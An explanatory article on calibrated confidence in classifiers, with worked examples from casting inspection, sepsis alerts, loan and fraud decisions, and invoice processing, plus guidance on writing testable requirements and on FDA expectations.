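# Calibrated uncertainty in healthcare, finance and manufacturing classifiers: why it is required and how it is checked

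## What a classifier's confidence means

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as diseased or healthy for a retinal scan, default or repayment for a loan application, and sound or defective for a photograph of a casting. Most classifiers also output a probability for the class they choose, called their confidence. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and actual outcomes. If a hospital's classifier marks a set of scans as 80% likely to show disease, and about 80% of those patients have it, the classifier is calibrated at that level. Differences between low probabilities also matter. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) compares a scan with a 0.1% chance of disease to one with a 30% chance. A classifier would label both "healthy", but a doctor would probably order further tests only for the second.

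The practice of checking stated probabilities against outcomes comes from weather forecasting and is much older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. In the group between 40% and 49%, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%, so the stated probabilities were slightly too low. This check requires a long series of forecasts rather than a single one, and the same holds for a classifier's predictions.

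### From scores to probabilities

Many current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm changes these parameters step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. The developer chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the dropout rate (the share of the network that is switched off at random at each training step). Running an input through the network once to get an output is called a forward pass.

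At the end of a forward pass the network has one raw score per class, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For three classes with scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class 1 is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)),

and likewise for the other two. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, describe a suitable task, which is to sort people into hypertensive, elevated and non-elevated blood pressure from the optical pulse signal that a smartwatch records. Suppose the scores for one recording are 2, 1 and 0, in that order. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and division gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is "hypertensive", with 67% confidence.

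Doubling every score, to 4, 2 and 0, changes the results to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A network with doubled scores would choose the same class for every recording, and so make the same mistakes, but its confidence here would be 87%. At most one of the two confidence figures can match the share of such recordings that really come from hypertensive people. Softmax only guarantees positive numbers that sum to one, so it can't establish which figure, if either, is correct.

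Any agreement with real frequencies therefore has to come from training. Networks are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that a model at the minimum of this objective would be perfectly calibrated, given unlimited data. Real training sets are limited, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how networks trained on them become overconfident. A large network soon classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, and training can then reduce cross-entropy further by raising the network's confidence. In the blood-pressure example, doubling the scores cuts the loss on a correctly classified recording from 0.41 to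 0.14 without changing any decision. The extra confidence does no harm on the training examples, where the answers are right anyway, but it is too high on new patients, because some of their answers are wrong.

Training examples therefore cannot be used to judge confidence, so developers split their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, adjust the scores or set thresholds on a calibration set that is never used in training, and keep the test set unused until the final measurement. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Guo and colleagues had 1.3 million images for training, 25,000 for calibration and 25,000 for testing. They allowed the calibration set to be used for choosing hyperparameters as well. Separate sets are safer, because a model tuned on a set of cases tends to look better on those cases than it will elsewhere.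 Medical datasets are seldom as large as ImageNet. One dataset in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) has 780 breast ultrasound images, so a held-out set of one tenth would contain only 78.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the class the model chooses and C for its confidence. The model is calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

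P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) = c.

A classifier is calibrated when, among all cases with confidence c, the proportion of correct answers is c. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases with confidence 0.7, of which seven are right.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores separate one class from another, whatever their numerical values. The table shows how much the two properties can differ. It gives the probability of default that three models assign to ten invented loan applicants, three of whom later default.

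| Applicants | Outcome | Inflated model | Base-rate model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | default | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | repay | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | repay | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The inflated model discriminates perfectly because it scores every defaulter higher than every repayer, and any cut-off between 0.90 and 0.95 sorts all ten people correctly. But its scores are far too high as probabilities. A bank that relied on them would expect about nine defaults and see three. The base-rate model gives everyone the overall default rate of 30%. It is perfectly calibrated, since three of the ten people default, but it is useless for deciding whom to refuse because everyone gets the same score. The two-group model is also calibrated, since three of the five people given 60% default and nobody given 0% does, and it identifies half the applicants as safe to lend to.

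Some of these faults are easier for a developer to fix than others. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the average squared error of a set of probabilities splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part is the error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different outcomes. The calibration and refinement parts are 0.57 and 0 for the inflated model, 0 and 0.21 for the base-rate model, and 0 and 0.12 for the two-group model. Changing the inflated model's scores from 0.95 to 1 and from 0.90 to 0 would remove all its error. This kind of change can't improve the base-rate model, because it gives every case the same score.

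With more than two classes, the definition above covers only the class the model chose, so an error in the most important probability can go unnoticed. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.7 for harmless mole, 0.2 for another benign growth and 0.1 for melanoma for each of ten skin lesions. Seven turn out to be moles, one is another benign growth and two are melanomas. The 70% confidence was exactly right, but melanoma was twice as common as predicted. Lane makes the general point that safety-critical decisions often depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

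Class-wise calibration is stricter. It requires that, among cases assigned probability s for class k, a fraction s belong to that class, or P(Y = k | pₖ = s) = s for every class k and value s. Checking for it would reveal the melanoma error in those ten cases. However, it still pools all cases with the same probability for one class, regardless of their probabilities for the other classes, so errors within the pool can cancel out. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example of this with 40 cases in four groups of ten.

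| Probabilities for classes A, B, C | True classes among the ten |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class A has probability 0.4 in two of the groups and occurs 3 times in one and 5 times in the other. That makes 8 times in 20 cases, or 40%, as required. The frequencies for every other class and probability value also match. But none of the four rows matches its own outcomes. Even the plain confidence is miscalibrated, since the classifier is right in only 7 of the 20 cases whose highest probability is 0.4, or 35%.

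Full multiclass calibration closes this gap by requiring that, among all cases given the probability vector (s₁, …, s_K), each class k occurs with frequency sₖ. It implies both of the weaker conditions. Few people can check it, because the number of possible vectors grows so quickly with the number of classes. With probabilities rounded to tenths, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten, and each needs enough cases to measure the class frequencies.

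Even full calibration applies only to groups. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a fully calibrated classifier can be far from the true probability for an individual input, and the base-rate model above is an example. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) observes that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is for her, not how reliable the test is on average. Calibration brings her closer to knowing this only if the groups are narrow, which depends on the classifier's discrimination.

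### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Low confidence can have different causes. For example, a smartwatch classifier may look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in the pulse signal. If the watch slips on the wrist, the recording shows movement instead of the heartbeat. Harris and colleagues name sensor displacement and poor contact as possible sources of false results. More training would not recover the rhythm from that recording. This is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because the case itself is ambiguous.

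Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt that more training data could remove. It can arise when a factory uses a camera to sort coated metal parts and switches to a supplier whose coating is matt instead of glossy. The pictures are sharp, and an experienced inspector could judge the parts at a glance, but the training set contained no matt parts. The plant should therefore photograph and label some matt parts, whereas the patient should repeat the recording.

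A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known. The chance of heads, averaged over everything the observer considers possible, is one half in both cases. They also show that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. A motion sensor in the watch might therefore make some unreadable recordings readable, though the model would need more data to train.

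Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more training data of the same sort may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. In his construction, all training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden switch sets the label in a second region that the training data never reach. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second would remove it. The factory has much the same problem if glossy parts carry no information about defects under a matt coating. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has taken on so many meanings that researchers should replace it with measures derived from the decision at hand. For someone running a clinic or a production line, the split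 is still useful for deciding what to do next, provided they also ask where the new data would come from.

Data uncertainty also makes "correct" harder to define. Standard adjustment methods compare confidence with one recorded label per case, which *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies as their weakness when annotators genuinely disagree. If ten specialists split six to four on every image in a group and the dataset records only the majority label, a classifier that always predicts that label with 100% confidence will appear perfectly calibrated.

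### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Nothing in the camera's design ensures that it will report low confidence on its first matt part. Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes and has no option for "none of the above". Rudner and Toner give the example of a postcode reader that scans a squashed insect on the page and has to divide its probability among the ten digits. Giving each digit 10% would be a sensible response, but it isn't guaranteed.

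*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, a common type of network approaches 100% confidence as an input moves away from the training data in almost any fixed direction. These networks are built from the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Beyond some distance, an input moving in a fixed direction stays in one region, where the scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the distance. Softmax converts larger gaps into higher confidence. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, while scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 99.3%. Temperature scaling, a popular correction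 that divides all scores by a constant, only increases the distance at which the network becomes nearly certain.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can in principle produce high-confidence predictions there. It applies more directly to numerical inputs with no natural upper limit, such as an income field in a credit application. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents the behaviour the theorem describes. That guarantee concerns inputs very far from the training data, and a matt coating may be only a short distance away.

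Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on medical imaging, that an uncertain prediction can prompt a second reading or another test, while a confident error may give no sign that anyone should look again.

### Overconfidence and its exceptions

Poor calibration became a prominent research topic in 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but their confidence was much too high. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 for a five-layer design from the 1990s.

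Later networks did not continue the trend. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models in 2021 and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolution (sliding small pattern detectors across an image, as earlier networks do). In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that newer models such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the Vision Transformer. But when the team retrained several designs on four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks were both more accurate and better calibrated. The study did not isolate the causes, which could be the architecture, the training data or the training method.

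Small, older models can be overconfident too. Lane cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a simple statistical model common in credit scoring, is inherently overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters. A hospital or bank therefore cannot tell from a model's age, size or published benchmark whether its confidence will be too high or too low, and has to measure this on its own labelled cases.

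## Why hospitals, banks and factories ask for it, and how to write the requirement

Organizations want calibrated confidence scores because they use them to make decisions. A doctor compares the score with the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, a bank multiplies it by the size of a loan, and a factory uses it to decide whether to ship, scrap or check a part. A wrong score can therefore lose money or harm patients, and the loss is easiest to calculate for the factory.

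### The cost of a wrong probability

Suppose a classifier gives each casting a probability p of being defective. Shipping a defective part costs the manufacturer 200 in returns and repairs, and scrapping a good one costs 4. A manual check costs 1 and always gives the right answer. The expected cost of each choice for one part is:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ship | 200p |
| Scrap | 4(1 − p) |
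| Check | 1 |

Shipping is cheaper than checking if 200p is less than 1, so the manufacturer should ship when p is below 0.005. Scrapping is cheaper than checking if 4(1 − p) is less than 1, so the manufacturer should scrap when p is above 0.75. An inspector should check parts between the two thresholds.

Suppose the classifier assigns a defect probability of 0.004 to each of 1,000 parts, but 2% of them are defective. Under the rule, the manufacturer ships them at an average cost of 4 each, when a check would have cost 1, and so loses 3,000 compared with checking them all. The opposite error costs much less. If the classifier assigns 0.02 and the true rate is 0.004, the manufacturer pays 1 to check each part instead of an expected 0.80 to ship it, and loses 200 over 1,000 parts.

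The thresholds also depend on how accurate the check is. If inspectors miss one defect in ten and ship it, a check costs 1 + 20p. The shipping threshold rises only from 0.005 to about 0.0056, but the scrapping threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.125. A plant should therefore measure its inspectors' error rate before it sets the thresholds.

### Guard bands in manufacturing

Factories allowed for measurement uncertainty long before they had classifiers. The current international rule is ISO 14253-1, part of ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017). Suppose a shaft must be between 20.000 and 20.100 mm wide, and the gauge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm. A reading of 20.099 mm is within the limits, but there is a 42% chance that the shaft is too wide.

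The standard handles such readings with guard bands, strips just inside the limits where a reading does not prove that the part meets the specification. By default, an inspector accepts a part only if its true size has at least a 95% probability of meeting the specification. For this gauge the guard band is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 0.008 mm, so the inspector accepts readings from 20.008 to 20.092 mm. Earlier editions defaulted to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which ISO replaced with the 95% probability to keep the risk constant.

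If the same 95% is required to prove that a part is bad, a reading between 20.092 and 20.108 mm cannot prove the part either good or bad. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), an identical Indian edition, calls this range the uncertainty zone. Someone who has to prove that a part conforms must reject it if its reading falls in this zone, while someone who has to prove that it does not conform must accept it. The standard advises suppliers and customers to agree on a method in advance.

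A classifier's "check" zone plays a similar role, but a plant can't simply adopt the standard's 95%. A shaft at the edge of the acceptance zone has a 5% chance of being out of specification, and with the costs above, shipping it would cost 10 on average. The standard also leaves out prior knowledge of how much the parts vary, whereas a classifier's probabilities depend on how common defects were in its training data. Finally, the standard applies only to measured quantities such as a width, not to judging a scratch in a photograph.

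A laboratory that checks measuring instruments can limit the risk of false acceptance at each measurement point or overall (Zumbrun, Jester and Cenker, 2025). A manufacturer of castings has the same choice. The threshold of 0.005 limits the risk that any one shipped part is defective, while a promise to customers usually concerns the share of defective parts in everything they receive.

Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, tested a "check" zone on a biological product. Gene therapies use viruses to carry DNA into a patient's cells, and a network sorted virus particles into empty ones and two kinds of filled ones. Errors matter because the wrong cargo can trigger an immune response. The network misclassified 16.8% of 310 test samples. When the researchers set aside the 34.5% of samples with the least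 reliable predictions, the error rate on the remaining 203 fell to 6.9%, or 14 errors. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. The study was a laboratory proof of concept, and a production line would also need enough people to examine about a third of its output.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A doctor's treatment threshold follows from the same kind of calculation. If treatment has benefit B for a patient who has the disease and does harm H to one who does not, it is worthwhile when the probability of disease, p, satisfies pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H). For a treatment whose benefit is 19 times its harm, the threshold is 5%. If a classifier gives a risk of 3% for patients whose real risk is 12%, the doctor will leave them untreated. Hospitals also refer cases in a middle range to a specialist or for another test, just as the factory sends some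 parts to an inspector.

The Epic Sepsis Model produces a widely used risk score that is not a probability. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets.

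Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool in 2021, covering almost 40,000 hospital stays. They measured discrimination by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63. The tool raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis.

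Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined the outcome. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary among hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognized. In a later study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when it was given only data from before any treatment or medical test.

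Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites. It also held up when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first suspected sepsis. But the same score meant different things in different places:

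| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many cases that it catches with its own threshold of 14. Each hospital therefore has to set its threshold using local outcomes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

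Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of a sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to staff. They note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Read as probabilities, the scores differed from the observed risk by an average of 5 percentage points. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk. Under another common definition of sepsis, the share of visits with sepsis fell to 1.2% and the average error rose to 7 points, with no change to the model.

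The results also depend on whether one evaluates whole hospital stays or hourly predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Using the highest relevant score in each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis. When they instead evaluated the score every hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been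 correct.

The second version is clearly better than the first at ranking patients, but its score will still mislead a doctor who reads it as a percentage. A hospital that buys this version because of a published AUROC does not know how many alerts its nurses will have to handle.

### Loans, fraud and invoices

Banks use probabilities in calculations as well as in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans of 10,000 each and loses 60% of the amount when a borrower defaults. If its classifier assigns every borrower a 2% default probability, the bank expects 20 defaults and a loss of 120,000. It sets that amount aside as a provision and adds about 1.2 percentage points to the interest rate to cover it. If the true probability is 5%, the expected loss is 300,000 and the bank should have added 3 points. A bank can rank its applicants perfectly and still lose money on the whole portfolio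 if its probabilities are too low. Where supervisors allow it, banks also use their own default probabilities to calculate how much capital they must hold.

In fraud detection, the probability threshold for reviewing a payment depends on its amount. If a review costs 5, it is worthwhile when the probability of fraud times the amount at stake exceeds 5, so the threshold is 5% for a payment of 100 and 0.1% for a payment of 5,000. A bank that reviewed the highest probabilities first would review a payment of 100 with a 4% risk (an expected loss of 4) before a payment of 5,000 with a 1% risk (an expected loss of 50).

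Better confidence estimates can be valuable in routine financial work, such as invoice processing at the Finnish company Basware. Its software extracts five important fields from each invoice, including the invoice number, the tax and the total. Six image models examine each invoice, and the system processes it automatically only if it is confident enough about all five fields. People check the remaining invoices. Basware had two confidence signals: the number of models that agreed, which could take only six values, and a measure based on statistics from the models' outputs, which was of poor quality.

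*Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) describes a separate classifier that predicts whether the system read all five fields correctly. The classifier compares heatmaps from the six models, which show each field's predicted location. When these locations differ between models, the extraction is more likely to be wrong. The team used 240,000 real invoices, with 80% for training the classifier, 10% for calibration and 10% for the final test.

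At the error rate Basware already accepted, the share of invoices that could go through automatically rose from 65.6% to 73.2%. People would have to check 268 invoices in every 1,000 instead of 344, or 22% fewer. The extra calculation takes about 0.1 seconds per invoice, and Basware did not have to change the six original models. The test used stored invoices, all single-page and in layouts the system recognized, so the gain on unusual invoices could be smaller. But some of the human labels were wrong, which makes the new scores look worse than they are.

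### When a good ranking is enough

Basware's gain can also be used to argue against requiring calibration at all. The last step of its new method adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, but because the adjustment is an increasing function, it doesn't change the order of the invoices. The best-ranked 73.2% would be the same invoices without it. The increase in coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, came from better discrimination. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that referral does not strictly require calibration. Das and colleagues found something similar with virus particles. Calibration alone raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%, and nearly all the benefit came from setting doubtful samples aside.

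A factory that applies a fixed rule can use uncalibrated scores. It can check labelled parts to find the score at which the risk of a defect reaches 0.5%, then ship every part that scores below it, whether that score is 0.005 or 0.3. This works if the costs are the same for every part, production is stable, there are enough labelled parts to locate the threshold, and nobody reads the score as a probability. The factory still needs outcome data, because finding the threshold means measuring the link between score and risk at that point.

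When inspectors are scarce, checking the least confident cases first can put the wrong parts at the front of the queue. A classifier is much less confident about a casting with a 50% chance of a defect than about one with a 2% chance, so this rule would check the 50% casting first. But scrapping that casting costs only 2 on average, so a check saves 1. The 2% casting costs an average of 4 to ship or 3.92 to scrap, so a check saves 2.92. The most valuable parts to check are those with a defect probability near 2%, where shipping and scrapping cost about the same, and the factory needs the probabilities themselves to find them.

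Calibration also makes later changes easier. If the cost of shipping a bad part doubles to 400, a factory with calibrated probabilities can simply lower its shipping threshold to 0.0025, while one with uncalibrated scores has to work out a new threshold from its labelled parts. Kivimäki and colleagues note that uncalibrated scores also need a new threshold after every retraining or significant change in the data. Calibration helps less in those cases, because retraining or new data can spoil it too, and someone has to collect new labelled cases either way. With calibrated scores, though, the developer corrects the probabilities once, and every threshold, price and provision that depends on them can stay the same.

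A buyer should therefore always ask for good discrimination. They should also ask for calibration if the predicted probabilities will be summed or read by a person, if the consequences of an error differ between cases, or if several sites share a threshold.

### Turning a wish into a testable requirement

Requests for uncertainty estimates often begin as a wish, such as "the model should know when it does not know". Nobody can test that sentence. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, offer a way to make it precise, developed at the German research organization Fraunhofer and at Volkswagen. It has five steps:

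1. Collect the demands in ordinary language and describe the inputs on which the uncertainty estimate must work.
2. Turn the demands into acceptance criteria.
3. Choose a method.
4. Plan the tests.
5. Run them.

If a test fails, the team may go back and change the method or the tests. Writing the criteria before choosing the method matters because a team that chooses its method first may write criteria that the method happens to meet.

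For the second step, the researchers list ten categories of demand. Three concern the quality of the uncertainty estimate: calibration over all the data, calibration in smaller regions, and usefulness for a later task such as spotting errors. Two concern the method, which should have good theoretical or experimental support and should separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty where that matters. Four are technical: the method should work on large networks, need little extra computing, barely reduce accuracy and be simple to build. The last covers demands specific to the application. Each measurable demand then becomes a criterion consisting of a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold for passing.

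One of their examples is a factory that wants to automate as much inspection as possible while fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant defective. This target covers the inspectors' mistakes as well as the classifier's. Suppose the plant makes 10,000 parts a day and refers 800 to inspectors, 40 of which are defective. If the inspectors miss one defect in ten, four defective parts leave the plant through manual inspection alone. The plant would then miss its target even if the classifier made no mistakes on the other parts, unless it changed the manual check or how it selects parts for it. The plant therefore has to divide its error allowance between the classifier and the inspectors before it sets a numerical requirement for either.

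For a classifier that refers doubtful cases, the three elements can be written out as eight parts. The table gives invented values for the casting line and a sepsis alert.

| Part | Casting line | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Defect probability after calibration, for a named model version | Highest sepsis probability so far in the stay |
| Population | All castings from one line; unfamiliar coatings must go to an inspector | All adult patients, with one named definition of sepsis |
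| Operating point | Ship below 0.005, scrap above 0.75, check the rest | Alert at 10% |
| Tolerated error | At most 2 defective parts per 1,000 shipped unchecked | At most 40% of sepsis cases without an earlier alert |
| Referral budget | At most 8% of parts in any shift | Alerts in at most 12% of stays |
| Subgroups | Same error limit for each supplier and camera | Same error limit in emergency, wards and intensive care |
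| Statistical confidence | 95% for each error limit | 95% for each error limit |
| Time per decision | 0.2 seconds, including the uncertainty estimate | A new score every 15 minutes |

The signal needs an exact definition because one model can produce several signals. Tuttle and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62 from the same sepsis scores.

The uncertainty estimate should cover a wider population than the classifier's decisions. A classifier trained on glossy parts need not sort matt ones correctly, but its uncertainty has to be high enough on matt parts that they go to an inspector. Sicking and colleagues suggest describing the population in two ways, by setting limits (on lighting or part type, for example) and by collecting examples that are clearly inside, clearly outside or on the border. If a borderline example contradicts the limits, the description needs revising.

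The requirement should set both a tolerated error and a referral budget. Otherwise a developer could meet the error limit with a useless system that refers every part, or the budget with one that refers none. Sicking and colleagues recommend checking every criterion for such loopholes. A calibration target on its own also has one, since a classifier can meet it by predicting the overall defect rate for every case. The referral budget should be based on the number of inspectors available. If the cost thresholds lead to more referrals than they can handle, the plant must hire more inspectors or accept a higher cost per part.

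Separate limits for subgroups prevent a good average from hiding a bad result in one subgroup. Suppose 90% of the parts shipped unchecked come from one supplier, with a defect rate of 0.1%, and 10% come from another, with a rate of 1.1%. The overall rate is 0.2%, which just meets the limit in the table, but the second supplier's rate is more than five times that limit. In the sepsis study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

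If the requirement doesn't state a level of statistical confidence, a developer could pass by testing very few cases. If 1.5% of shipped parts were defective, a developer who tested 200 would still find no defects about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 1,000, the plant needs about 1,500 shipped parts without a single defect, and more if it finds any. It needs as many again for each subgroup with its own limit, so the requirement should include only subgroups for which the plant can collect that much data.

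The time limit restricts the choice of method because some methods run the model many times for each case. Sicking and colleagues point out that a buyer who can't change a supplier's finished model can only add a step before or after it, much as Kivimäki and colleagues did with Basware's system. A hospital or bank that wants more than this has to ask for it before the supplier builds the model.

Sicking and colleagues also recommend that people from different fields, such as safety engineers, machine-learning researchers and product managers, write criteria independently and then compare them. An engineer might think of a dirty camera lens that a researcher would overlook, and the researcher might notice that a criterion limits errors but not referrals.

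## What regulators require and what they leave to the firm

Regulators of medical devices and banks generally expect firms to test a model, report how well it performs and help users interpret its output, but they let the firm choose the measure and the pass mark. European bank capital law also requires some banks to compare their predicted default rates with actual defaults, and to raise the predictions if they stay too low.

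The rules also differ in legal force. A firm that breaks a law can face a fine or lose a licence. Guidance describes how a regulator thinks a firm can meet its duties, but the firm may choose another way. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, for example when a factory and its customer agree to use the guard bands of ISO 14253-1.

### Medical devices in the United States

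A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes the evidence the agency would like to see in applications for devices that contain AI. The guidance would not bind anyone even in its final form. In it, "should" means suggested or recommended, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But the company still has to convince the FDA's reviewers, so it has good reason to supply the evidence the guidance describes.

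The draft may soon become final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A year earlier, according to MedTech Dive, it was on the agency's B-list, which the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as the guidance the agency intends to publish if resources permit.

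In the draft, the FDA writes that "information on the uncertainty of device outputs is also important", because it helps reviewers interpret the outputs. It suggests a repeatability or reproducibility study as evidence. In a repeatability study, the same operator measures the same patient several times with the same device, while in a reproducibility study the operators and devices vary.

Suppose a phone app takes five photographs of one mole and gives cancer probabilities of 0.62, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.64. The mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.045, or 7% of the mean, so the app is fairly consistent. But if only 30% of moles with such scores are cancerous, all five probabilities are far too high. A repeatability study can't reveal this error because, as the FDA notes, such a study does not measure the patient's true condition.

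The FDA deals with calibration more directly in its advice on describing and testing models. A company should explain any calibration of the model's output and how it chose its thresholds. For a device that gives each patient a continuous risk score, the FDA lists three methods of evaluation:

- a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk;
- a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows discrimination;
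- decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefits and harms of acting on the score at different treatment thresholds.

It adds that software that predicts the course of a disease may need a calibration analysis. For a device that only answers yes or no, it lists measures such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A sepsis tool that shows doctors a 12% risk would therefore need different evidence from one that only sounds an alert, even if both contained the same model.

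The FDA also uses "calibration" for procedures that users regularly perform to keep a device working properly, such as adjusting a sensor. A hospital that finds the word in a product's documents should check which meaning applies.

The draft's 95% confidence intervals are also easy to misread, because they describe uncertainty about the test result rather than the confidence for one patient. Suppose a company's goal is to detect at least 85% of cancers, and its device detects 90 out of 100. The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the company has not shown that the device meets the goal. If the device detected 900 out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 88% to 92%, and the company would have shown that it does. Neither result would show whether 90% of the patients given a 90% probability of cancer actually have it.

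The company sets its own goal before the study and has to justify it clinically. Two makers of similar devices could therefore choose different goals. The FDA recommends calibration plots but does not state how large a gap between predicted and observed risk is acceptable.

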